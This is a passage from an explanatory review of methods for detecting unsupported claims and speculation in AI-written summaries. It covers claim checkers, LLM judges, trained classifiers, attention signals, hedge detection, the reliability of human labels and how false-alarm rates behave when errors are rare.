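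Liu and colleagues' scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They were 4% to 10% closer to the human scores than those from a method based on Song and colleagues' claims. Biographies consist largely of names, dates and jobs, so they are a weak test of whether a method can detect speculation about causes.

### Speculation that never reaches the checker

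Some extractors discard speculation before checking starts. Song and colleagues instruct their model to leave out hypotheticals, opinions and advice. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) go further in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* with a method called Claimify, which removes content it classifies as unverifiable, discards any sentence whose meaning it can't determine from the context, and splits what remains into claims.

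In the Claimify paper's examples, the tool dropped a whole sentence about how a treatment "could revolutionize transplantation", citing the word "could". In a sentence about threatened organisms, it kept the description of the threats but cut the prediction that some "may not survive much longer". It also kept the statement that Islamic calligraphy developed various styles, but cut a clause about what those styles reflected about the civilisation.

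*Peerify* (2026) checks claims in peer reviews and filters out speculative statements. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats speculation about the future as unverifiable unless it comes with an explicit condition.

These rules work poorly for summaries because a checker can easily find out whether the source made a prediction. They make more sense for checking facts on the web, where nobody can look up whether a treatment will revolutionise medicine. If the clinic summary ended with "which could damage patients' trust", Claimify would probably remove the clause, and it wouldn't count towards the final score. A summary with three supported claims and three discarded guesses would score 100%.

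Such a filter would probably keep the word "faulty", because it looks like an ordinary fact. It is less certain to keep "leaving patients frustrated". Someone could verify that by asking the patients, but it has the same form as the interpretive clauses that Claimify cuts.

An extractor can also miss verifiable facts. Metropolitansky and Larson tested several methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. Claimify's claims covered 88% of the verifiable pieces of information, compared with 56% for Song and colleagues' method. Song and colleagues' method was slightly better at leaving out unverifiable material, but this seems to be partly because it extracts less.

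Some medical software does the opposite. *VeriFact* (2025) checks clinical text against patients' records. Its extraction prompt defines a claim as a single assertion that may be factual or a hypothesis, and requires a list that covers all the information in the text. It should therefore keep a statement such as "the cough is likely a secondary symptom" for checking. This rule is better for summaries because a hedged guess can still mislead a reader about what the source contains.

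### Question answering

Other detectors turn the summary into questions. The software picks a phrase from the summary, writes a question to which that phrase is the answer, and has a question-answering model look for the answer in the source. If the model finds a different answer or none at all, the phrase may be unsupported.

For the clinic summary, the software might select "frustrated" and generate the question "How did patients feel?" The notice doesn't contain an answer, so the software should flag the word. It might then select "two and a half hours" and generate the question "How long was the system down?" The notice gives only "from 9:10 to 11:40", which shares no words with the summary's answer, so the software has to calculate the duration to avoid a false alarm.

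Whether the software flags "faulty" depends on the question it generates. The notice contains no answer to "What was wrong with the update?", but it answers "What happened before the outage?" with "an update", which the software might accept as close enough to "a faulty update". A detector that generates questions only about names, dates and noun phrases may never produce one that isolates the adjective.

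Ferracane and colleagues tested two question-answering detectors, QuestEval and QAFactEval, on the conversation summaries in which they had found circumstantial inferences. Neither did better than guessing. They also tried to locate errors by marking every phrase for which QAFactEval found no answer, but this worked poorly too.

### LLM judges

The simplest way to use a language model as a detector is to give it the source and the summary and ask whether the source supports everything in the summary. Ferracane and colleagues compared this direct question with a more elaborate method of their own.

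One method uses a separate prompt for each type of error. The prompt for circumstantial inference defines the term and asks the model to extract the shortest stretches of the summary that fit it. Other prompts look for errors such as faulty logic, facts added from general knowledge, and statements attributed to the wrong person. A verification prompt then shows the model each extracted stretch in its sentence and asks it to rate how well the source supports it, from 1 to 5. The method discards extracted stretches that score 5, and the summary fails if any others remain.

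In the clinic summary, the prompt for circumstantial inference might extract both "faulty" and "two and a half hours", since neither is in the notice. Verification should then give the duration a 5 and drop it, because it follows from the times, and give "faulty" a lower score. This step removes some false alarms, so the extraction prompts can flag details fairly readily.

The researchers scored the methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries caught and the share of faithful ones passed. A detector that passes everything catches none of the first group and passes all of the second, so it gets 50%, the same as guessing. These are the results for summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B:

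| Method | No examples in the prompt | Four examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval (question answering) | 49.5% | |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 39.8% | |
| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 49.7% | |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 46.9% | |
| Direct question | 60.3% | 61.6% |
| One general prompt for unsupported stretches, then verification | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| One prompt per error type, then verification | 68.0% | 70.3% |

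The best result, 70.3%, is ten points above the direct question without examples. It is about nine points above the direct question with four examples, which is the fairer comparison because the best method also had four examples. Roughly three of those nine points came from asking for specific stretches of text and verifying them, and the rest came from using separate prompts.

QAFactEval's score of 39.8% is odd, because a detector that scores below 50% would do better with all its verdicts reversed. The researchers had to choose a cut-off for each of the four older detectors using only about 150 summaries, and a poor cut-off may explain part of the result.

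Even the best method was bad at finding the exact words that human annotators had marked. It found 31% of what they marked, and only 36% of what it marked matched their annotations. The two human fact-checkers agreed with each other more closely, at 67% on the same kind of measure.

The direct question had reached a balanced accuracy of 72% to 73% on summaries from older models. The drop to about 60% fits the change in the errors. A judge can spot a wrong verb by comparing two sentences, but most readers of the conversation would infer "their son", and a language model may do the same.

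These results date from 2024, and developers have since replaced both the judges and the models that wrote the summaries. Newer judges usually check smaller pieces of text. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) found that asking the judge about one sentence at a time worked better than showing it a whole summary. Its judge explains each verdict and identifies the type of error. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) also covers error types, giving judges either a basic definition of hallucination or a list of finer categories for each sentence of a conversation's summary.

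*Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a particularly strict prompt, under which a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim in it. The judge has to reject unsupported inferences and, when in doubt, the whole sentence. This prompt should catch the clinic's "faulty update", but the judge would reject the whole sentence without showing which words are unsupported.

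*CLATTER* (2025) prompts the judge model to split each sentence into its smallest checkable parts, label each part as supported, contradicted or neutral, and reject the sentence if any part is contradicted or neutral. This is a form of claim checking in which one model does all the steps in a single answer.

### Small trained classifiers

Using a large model to check every claim is expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, which contain 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. A much smaller model can do this work if it is trained on suitable data.

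Such data is hard to collect, so the MiniCheck researchers had GPT-4 write much of it. They split a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined, then wrote a document containing all these sentences. To create a near miss, the researchers left one sentence out of a new version of the document, which then had only half the evidence for one fact and did not support the claim.

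For the clinic, the claim might be that a faulty update caused the outage, and the two sentences might be "Monday's update deleted a settings file" and "The booking system can't start without that file". A reader who saw only one of them might suspect the update but couldn't be sure. Examples like this resemble circumstantial inference, so they should teach a model to tell a hint from proof.

In a second method, the researchers started with documents written by people. They had GPT-4 summarise parts of them, deleted sentences from the documents one at a time and checked which claims still had support. The two methods together produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset.

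The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten datasets at about one four-hundredth of the cost, and did not need to split sentences into claims first. It scores each sentence, and by default a sentence passes if it scores above 0.5. The clinic summary should fail, but the score wouldn't show why, or whether the summary added to its source or contradicted it.

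*LettuceDetect* (2025) marks individual words using a small model trained on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which annotators had marked the hallucinated stretches. The model reads the source, question and answer together, up to 4,096 tokens, and gives each token of the answer a probability of being hallucinated. The software then joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5. Ideally, it would mark only "faulty" and "leaving patients frustrated" in the clinic summary, so an editor would know which words to check.

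A classifier like this learns to flag what its annotators considered an error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that when annotators re-annotated 408 of RAGTruth's test examples, the number of marked spans of text rose from 86 to 865. If the training examples have similar gaps, the classifier has learned to accept many additions that a stricter annotator would mark.

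### Signals from the model that wrote the text

Other detectors look for warning signs in the model that produced the summary. The easiest sign to obtain is disagreement between repeated samples. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method based on this sign, has the model generate the same summary several times, with some randomness, and checks whether each claim appears in the other versions. It needs no access to the model's internals, but Faujdar and Kadvani point out that it multiplies the cost of generating the text.

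Comparing a summary with other samples from the same model can catch a one-off invention but not a guess that the model makes every time. Suppose the software checks a summary against ten more samples and flags any claim that appears in fewer than five of them. If the model mentions frustrated patients in 20% of its summaries, the software will flag that claim about 97% of the time. If the model writes "faulty update" in 90% of them, the software will flag that claim less than once in 5,000 checks. The samples show how often the model makes a claim, and it may make a claim often even when the source doesn't support it.

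Checking whether summaries agree can also flag a sentence that the source supports. The notice states that staff took bookings by phone, but most short summaries would leave this out, so a summary that included it would look suspicious.

A second signal is attention. When a model writes a token, it gives weights to the earlier tokens, including those of the source, and the weights control how much each one contributes to the next step. *From Attribution to Abstention* tests whether these weights reveal unsupported sentences in medical summaries. Its method, ClinTrace, works as follows:

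1. Divide the source into sentences.
2. For each token of the summary, average the attention weights over all parts of the model that compute them.
3. Add up the weights within each source sentence and keep the largest total.
4. Combine these totals over the tokens of a summary sentence, for example by averaging them.

The score is higher when the model's attention was concentrated on particular source sentences as it generated the text, and the researchers treat a low score as a warning sign.

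They tested two models on doctor-patient conversations and radiology reports. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled about 38% of each model's summary sentences as not fully supported. The table compares the attention score with a simpler one, which represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers and measures how close each summary sentence is to the nearest source sentence.

| Model that wrote the summaries | AUROC, attention | AUROC, similarity of meaning |
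|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 0.586 | 0.697 |

If someone picked one unfaithful and one faithful sentence written by the medical model, the unfaithful one would have the lower attention score about 77% of the time. For the general model the figure is 59%, which is close to chance. Even 59% is probably too high, because the researchers tried several ways of combining the tokens' scores and reported the best one for each model. Averaging, which worked best for the medical model, gave only 51.8% for the general one.

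The researchers suggest that medical training gives a model more structured attention. They tested only one model of each kind, so the effect of medical training is hard to separate from any other difference between the two. The simpler score did as well as attention for one model and much better for the other, so attention's main advantage is that it takes almost no extra computation while the model writes.

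The medical model's scores could still help a busy reader. When the researchers withheld the 20% of its sentences with the lowest scores, the supported share of the rest rose from 61.7% to 72.6%. By these figures, about four in five of the withheld sentences were unsupported. But more than half of the unsupported sentences stayed in the summaries, so a clinician would still need to check the remaining text.

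Attention also seems poorly suited to detecting circumstantial inferences. When a model writes "faulty", it may well attend strongly to the notice's sentence about the update, because the guess comes from that sentence. The word would then get a high score even though the sentence doesn't support it. The researchers acknowledge that strong attention to a passage doesn't prove that a claim is based on it.

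A third group of detectors uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. *CORTEX* (2026) trains a detector to recognise hallucinated tokens from these numbers in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. It gives each answer the score of its most suspicious token. CORTEX also smooths its labels, setting the chance that one token's label carries over to the next at 0.993. This much smoothing probably suits long invented passages better than a single word such as "faulty".

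Methods that use attention or activations need access to the model's internals. Most people who use a commercial model online don't have this access, so they can only use repeated sampling or detectors that compare the finished text with its source.

### Hedges and other language cues

Researchers were looking for speculation in text long before language models wrote summaries. BioScope, a collection of medical and biological texts that Vincze and colleagues released in 2008, marks words that signal uncertainty or negation and the part of the sentence each one affects. In 2010 Farkas and colleagues organised a contest, the CoNLL-2010 shared task, in which teams built software to find uncertain sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles, and to identify which words each hedge applied to. In "The update may have caused the outage, and staff took bookings by phone", the software should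 mark "may" and identify that it applies only to the first half.

A basic hedge detector is a list of words. The one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) contains "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain", plus all forms of "seem" and "appear". The detector matches whole words, so "maybe" doesn't count as "may", and it ignores a match if a word such as "not" or "never" appears within the three words before it.

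According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), hedge words reliably signal uncertainty when they occur, but detecting them depends heavily on the field. For example, a doctor who writes "query fracture" is expressing doubt, but "query" isn't on the list above.

The main problem with applying this research to summaries is that it covers only speculation that the writer has marked. The clinic summary contains no hedges, so a hedge detector would not flag it. It would flag "The update may have caused the outage", which is less misleading. Having few hedges can even be a bad sign in a summary if the source had many.

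A more promising use is to compare the certainty of the source with that of the summary. The software could match each claim in the summary with the relevant passage in the source, then rate how firmly the claim is stated in each, perhaps as absent, possible, probable or certain. If the summary's rating is higher, the summary has probably lost a hedge. Suppose the clinic's notice had added, "The supplier thinks the update may be to blame." The software would rate the claim as possible in the notice but certain in the summary, which says "faulty update", and could flag the difference. If it also recorded whose opinion each statement was, it could catch attribution drift.

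An LLM judge can make this comparison without a word list. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a judge receives a document, a central claim from it and a model's summary. The summary counts as faithful only if it keeps the claim's meaning and "epistemic strength", so if the document states that a study "proved" something, the summary must be equally firm. A separate label covers summaries that weaken the claim. To catch lost hedges, the judge would need to look for summaries that strengthen it.

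The comparison would be easier if software didn't have to infer the source's certainty from its wording. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which studies systems that compress information into stored notes, proposes giving each note a separate field for how certain the source was. The source's certainty is different from the model's own confidence, which could be high for "faulty update" even when the notice leaves the cause open.

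The clinic's actual notice is harder to check because it gives no cause, so it has no hedge that the summary could drop. Before rating the cause as "absent", the software has to search the whole notice and confirm that nothing in it supports the claim. To do that, it again has to tell a hint from proof.

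## How far can detection scores and human labels be trusted?

Researchers usually score a detector by how often it agrees with human labels. The score means little if the labelers disagreed with each other or approved text that broke their own rules. It can also mislead when people later use the detector on text where errors are of different kinds or much rarer.

### Labels for borderline additions

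Bao and colleagues took ten models' summaries of the same 66 passages and had annotators mark every stretch of text that was, or might be, a hallucination. The annotators labelled a clear hallucination "benign", as in Vectara's review of DeepSeek-R1's summaries, if a reader would accept or welcome it, and "unwanted" otherwise. They labelled a stretch "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination.

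These definitions leave a lot to the annotator's judgment. Someone labelling "faulty" in the clinic summary could choose "benign" because updates often break things, "unwanted" because the notice does not establish the cause, or "questionable" because they can see both sides.

Agreement among annotators was 0.75 for summaries that were either clean or unwanted, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate class. Both figures reflect agreement after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, although most were experts in hallucination detection.

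The choice of label changes how models compare. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated under each of three rules. The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose passages that detectors had disagreed on.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
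| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

GPT-4o does better than GPT-3.5 Turbo if only unwanted content counts, but worse if all unsupported content counts. Counting all of it also widens Claude's gap behind GPT-4o from 10 points to 18, because Claude made many additions that annotators considered benign.

Ding and colleagues criticise the definitions of "benign" and "questionable" as vague, and list labels that they consider wrong. In one case, a passage mentioned the 46th year of the Booker Prize and a summary called it the 2014 prize. None of the annotators flagged this, although the passage doesn't give the year. In another, five holes-in-one on a single day equalled a golf record, but a summary said that one player had equalled it with his own two. This is false, but one of the four annotators called it benign and two called it questionable.

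Ding and colleagues built their own benchmark, VeriGray, around a decision tree that an annotator applies to each sentence:

1. If the sentence states no fact, label it "no fact".
2. If the document entails it, label it "explicitly supported" or, if the support has to be worked out, "implicitly supported".
3. If the document contradicts it, label it "contradicting".
4. If the document and outside knowledge together entail it, label it "out-dependent". Otherwise, label it "fabricated".

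A sentence is "ambiguous" if it has several readings that lead to different labels. For example, one passage reported Turkey's claim that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary wrote "Syrian airspace". Whether the summary is right depends on whose airspace "its" refers to.

Under the tree, annotators judge whether they can verify information rather than whether readers would welcome it. They searched the web and had to cite a reliable page for every out-dependent sentence. This test is easier to apply consistently, but it makes the label depend on what is online. As under Perez's scheme, "faulty update" would change class once the supplier had confirmed it. The tree also gives the same label to a fact that every reader knows and an obscure one that took an annotator ten minutes to find.

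VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Ding and colleagues built it from documents and summaries in Bao and colleagues' benchmark, discarding the old labels and adding summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 63% |
| Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Fabricated | 11% |
| Contradicting | about 3% |
| Out-dependent | 8% |
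| Ambiguous | under 1% |

Most speculation, including unconfirmed circumstantial inferences, would fall into the fabricated class. That class also includes invented names and misread records, so 11% is closer to an upper limit on speculation than an estimate of it.

About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, meaning they were fabricated or contradicted the source. Another 15% were labeled out-dependent or ambiguous, one of the two highest shares among the models. A strict reader who also counted those sentences as unfaithful could put GPT-5's rate at about 21%.

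Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences, 3%. This is hard to reconcile with Bao and colleagues' finding that 49% of its summaries contained something unwanted. The summaries in VeriGray average five sentences. If Claude's did too, a rate of 3% per sentence could affect at most 15% of its summaries. Ding and colleagues had removed documents that contradicted themselves or were short compared with their summaries, which probably made the task easier. But the gap is so large that differences in the two teams' labelling rules probably explain some of it.

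### Detectors on clear and unclear sentences

Ding and colleagues then tested detectors on VeriGray. For the main comparison, they kept only the sentences that were clearly faithful or unfaithful and dropped the out-dependent, ambiguous and no-fact ones. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
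| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 81.4% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.9% | 64.8% | 62.8% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 61.8% | 27.9% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2% | 23.0% | 86.8% |

The best detector missed three in ten unfaithful sentences, and a third of its flags were wrong. MiniCheck missed more than seven in ten.

Two details of the design favour GPT-5. The annotators had already done the hard part of the search, because GPT-5 could retrieve only the web pages they had saved while labelling. Ding and colleagues also ran five LLM judges, including GPT-5, over the clear sentences and sent every disagreement back to the annotators for review before finalising the labels. If the annotators sometimes changed their labels to match GPT-5's, the final labels are slightly biased in its favour.

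The sentences left out of the comparison are even harder to classify. Every LLM judge recognised few of the out-dependent sentences and classified most of them as faithful. With retrieval, GPT-5 was right more often when it used the out-dependent label, but it didn't find more of these sentences. Ding and colleagues suggest that the judges failed to detect when they were relying on their own knowledge. For example, a judge may miss that the document never says Jack Nicklaus's green jackets are the prize for winning the Masters, because it already has that information. This does little damage when the addition is true, but it makes detecting speculation less reliable, because a judge may just as easily supply an unstated link between an update and an outage.

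### Labels for whole summaries

Many benchmarks have only one label for each summary. In principle, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tests whether annotators apply this rule.

Suppose a summary has three sentences, and a judge scores them 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means faithful. The strict rule takes the minimum, 0, so the summary fails. The average is 0.67, so an annotator who goes by general impression may pass it. The researchers had five open models score every sentence in four benchmarks, then checked whether the human labels correlated better with the minimum or the average.

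With the largest judge, the average correlated better with human labels than the minimum did on all four benchmarks, though sometimes only slightly. The correlations were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum on HaluEval, but 0.41 and 0.40 on DiverSumm. The average also did better on all four benchmarks with one of the smaller judges, but results with the other three were less consistent. The average was clearly better on two benchmarks, and the evidence from the other two was only partial.

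Judges' mistakes could make the average fit better than the minimum even if the annotators had followed the strict rule perfectly, because one mistaken flag pulls the minimum down to 0 but barely changes the average. The researchers calculated how often a judge would have to be wrong for this to undermine their test. When they compared the judges with a person's labels for 492 sentences, every judge was wrong less often than that.

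For each benchmark, an annotator also reviewed up to 25 summaries that people had passed but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the average fitted better | Passed summaries that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
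| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

If the reviewed cases are typical, roughly three in ten of the AggreFact-Other summaries that human annotators labeled accurate contain an error. The confirmed errors included overstatements, wrong attributions and invented content.

HaluEval is weaker evidence about human readers than it looks from these numbers. Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT, which also wrote the hallucinated summaries. The faithful summaries appear to be the news sites' own reference summaries, so an error in one would show that reference summaries contain errors, as the XSum study did, rather than that an annotator missed it. AggreFact-Other is therefore the one clear case based on people's verdicts. Even there, some annotators may have noticed an addition and judged it harmless, which is leniency rather than averaging.

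The partial results don't rule out such errors in the other two benchmarks. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the average beat the minimum by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from annotators who averaged. But only 2% of the passed summaries in that benchmark were flagged by all five judges, so it probably has few errors of this kind.

The researchers found the same pattern within single sentences when they split them into smaller claims. The clinic summary's claims average 0.6, so an annotator who reads it as one sentence might well accept it. Scored against that label, a detector that correctly flags the word "faulty" would lose a point, and one that averages its scores would gain one.

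### Planted errors and unfamiliar text

Natural errors are rare and take a long time to label, so researchers often plant errors in text instead. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors that find planted errors also find natural ones.

The researchers started with transcripts of medical consultations and the matching clinical notes. To plant an error, they had a language model remove a fact from the transcript and left the note unchanged. For example, if the patient complained of knee pain, the model rewrote the conversation without the complaint, so the transcript no longer supported the note's mention of "knee pain". Medical scribes checked the 570 altered transcripts and corrected about three lines for every four transcripts. To identify errors that arose naturally, scribes marked the mistakes,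 including unsupported inferences, in notes written by four language models.

A good detector should give worse scores to notes with more errors. The table shows how strongly each detector's score correlated with the number of errors.

| Detector | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AlignScore (sentence-level entailment) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
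| LLM asked to count unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| LLM that lists facts from both texts, then compares the lists | 0.43 | 0.36 |

FENICE performed best on planted errors but was almost useless on natural ones. Comparing lists of facts, a method that BN and colleagues developed themselves, worked much better on natural errors.

A likely reason for the lower correlations is that errors created by deleting source text differ from those a model makes itself. When a researcher deletes knee pain from a conversation, the note's claim about it loses all its support. A model's own additions often build on something in the source, as "faulty" does on the update, so they resemble supported text. Correlations can also fall because the number of errors varies less in one dataset than in another, but that can't be the main reason here, because the method that compares lists was tested on the same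 notes and its correlation fell little.

Even a correlation of 0.36 is modest, since it means the score accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error counts. The method also did worse outside medicine, with a correlation of 0.19 on XSum's news summaries. AlignScore did best there, with 0.28, although it was one of the weakest detectors on the clinical notes.

Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, found a similar problem with trained detectors. They converted six datasets of human-marked errors to one format and scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of erroneous words caught with the share of flags that are correct. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.83 on RAGTruth's question answering but 0.20 on biographies. GPT-5-mini, which was given only a prompt, stayed between 0.40 and 0.60 across all six tasks.

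F1 also depends on how common errors are. Annotators marked errors in 91% of the texts in one set of older summaries. A detector that flagged every text would catch all those with errors and be right 91% of the time, for an F1 of 0.95. Huang and Lane describe a detector that scored well on such data because it flagged nearly everything, but scored badly where errors were rare.

### Why GPT-4o scores both 1.5% and 15.9%

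Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which uses the detector HHEM, gave GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 1.5% in August 2025. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), which uses an LLM judge, gave it 15.9%. The two systems also differ in their tasks and documents.

The older leaderboard used 831 short documents, mostly news articles, and asked only for summaries. FaithJudge's rate combines four sets of responses:

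| Set | Hallucinated responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Bao and colleagues' passages | 29 of 72 | 40% |
| Summaries from RAGTruth | 15 of 150 | 10% |
| Answers to questions from RAGTruth | 7 of 139 | 5% |
| Descriptions of businesses from structured data | 30 of 150 | 20% |
| All | 81 of 511 | 15.9% |

The mix of tasks does not explain the gap. Among the summaries alone, the rate rises to 44 of 222, or 20%. The prompts don't explain it either, since both systems' prompts required the model to stick to the source, and FaithJudge's also prohibited it from inferring anything.

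Much of the difference in rates comes from the documents being summarized. Bao and colleagues chose passages that were hard to judge, and FaithJudge's rate of 40% on them is close to the 39% of GPT-4o summaries that human annotators had marked as unwanted. The RAGTruth sets are also harder than average, because Vectara removed every source on which none of the original models had hallucinated. The documents can also make a large difference when HHEM does the scoring. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 1.4% on Vectara's old test articles, and Vectara reported more than 10% for GPT-5 on the new ones, though the prompt also changed and the settings may have differed.

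The judges also differ. Before FaithJudge's LLM judge checks a summary, it is shown other models' summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. In one case from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the judge flagged Grok 3's summary for calling a chemical "carcinogenic" when the article had called it "reportedly carcinogenic".

On Bao and colleagues' passages, FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for summaries that were clearly clean or clearly unwanted, against 52.6% for the open version of HHEM. HHEM's published scores imply that it caught only about 8% of the unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the clean ones. Suppose 40% of a model's summaries are bad. A detector with those two rates would report

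0.40 × 8% + 0.60 × 2.5% = 4.7%

On the same documents, changing only the judge could reduce the figure from 40% to less than 5%. This is close to a worst case for HHEM, because the passages were selected as hard based on disagreements among detectors that included HHEM.

Vectara tested the judge's effect directly by having three different models judge the same 511 Gemini 2.0 Flash responses in FaithJudge. The judges flagged 31, 52 and 71 of the responses, so Gemini's rate ranged from 6% to 14%. The ranking of the three models tested changed less than their rates did, and Llama 4 Maverick came last under every judge.

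FaithJudge is the more accurate system, but it needs human annotations for other summaries of the same document. It can therefore rank models on a fixed set of articles, but an editor can't use it to check a summary of a new notice from a clinic.

### How many flags are correct?

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if unsupported sentences are rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences and 6% of them are unsupported, about the rate for GPT-5 in VeriGray. A detector that catches 70% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the rest has a balanced accuracy of 80%. It would correctly flag 42 sentences and wrongly flag 94, so about 69% of its flags would be false alarms.

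- Of the 60 unsupported sentences, it flags 42 and misses 18.
- Of the 940 supported sentences, it wrongly flags 94.

Only 42 of its 136 flags are correct, or 31%. In general, if a share π of sentences is unsupported, and the detector catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of correct flags (the precision) is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If half the sentences were unsupported, the same detector's precision would be 88%. Test sets usually contain far more errors than ordinary text, so published precision is often too optimistic for everyday use. Judging by its figures, GPT-5 with retrieval wrongly flagged about 6.5% of faithful sentences in VeriGray. Its precision would fall from 66% there to about 41% on text where 6% of sentences are unfaithful.

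Newer judges have the same problem. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with cheaper "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each. On 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol and one decision model, Perplexity Decider, both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses but wrongly flagged 28.8% of those without hallucinations. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged only 3.2%, and it cost less than a hundredth as much.

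About 35% of those responses contained a hallucination. The table applies the same error rates to a hypothetical 1,000 responses, of which only 6% contain one.

| Judge | Caught, out of 60 | False alarms, out of 940 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 56 | 271 | 17% |
| Perplexity Decider | 41 | 30 | 58% |

A hospital with enough staff to check 300 flags might still choose GPT-6 Sol because it misses only 4 bad responses instead of 19, but a newsroom with one editor would probably stop reading the model's flags within a week.

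Some of GPT-6 Sol's apparent false alarms may be real errors. A later re-annotation of part of RAGTruth showed that the original annotators had accepted much that stricter annotators would mark as errors. A judge that flags these errors scores worse against the original labels. This might also help explain why GPT-6 Sol did no better than the much older GPT-4o, which had a balanced accuracy of 85.1% on RAGTruth's summaries in 2025. However, the two tests covered different tasks.

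Automatic labels also depend on the instructions given to the judge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers to general questions. Judges told to check whether an answer stuck to a reference often labelled correct extra detail as hallucination. Most did this much less when asked whether the answer was true. Using a more capable judge did not remove the problem on its own. For summaries, the stricter check against a reference is usually the right one, but scores from the two kinds of prompt can't be compared.

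A detector with many false alarms can still help find sentences that need no further check. In the example with 1,000 sentences, the detector passes 864, of which 18 are unsupported. That is 2% of the passed sentences, compared with 6% of all sentences. Ding and colleagues found a similar drop when they accepted only the sentences that GPT-5 with retrieval labelled as explicitly supported. These made up more than 60% of all sentences, and fewer than 4% of them were unfaithful, compared with 14% overall.

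## Can a model be made to keep to its source or mark its own guesses?

Detectors check text after it is written, and someone then has to deal with what they flag. Developers can also try to change what the model writes, through the prompt, further training, the way it selects tokens, or a rule for when it should decline to answer. Many of these methods can reduce unsupported claims simply by making the model say less.

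### Instructions and references

The simplest remedy is a line in the prompt such as "Use only the text below." Such a line roughly halved two models' silent corrections in Li and colleagues' experiments, although a request for accuracy backfired in summaries of research papers. Source-only prompts still leave many errors. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a source-only prompt, a question and some retrieved passages. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 2% to 40% of the sentences that the models wrote in their own words were not supported by the passages.

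A stricter prompt requires a reference to a source passage after every claim. To write "leaving patients frustrated", the model would then need to cite a passage about patients, and the clinic's notice has none. It might drop the claim or cite an irrelevant passage. For "faulty", it could cite the sentence about Monday night's update, which doesn't mention a fault.

The evidence that citations help is weak. NotebookLM's lower error rate may be partly due to its citations, but when *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) added citations to a method for summarising long documents, the method's factual precision on legal cases fell from 57.5 to 54.9.

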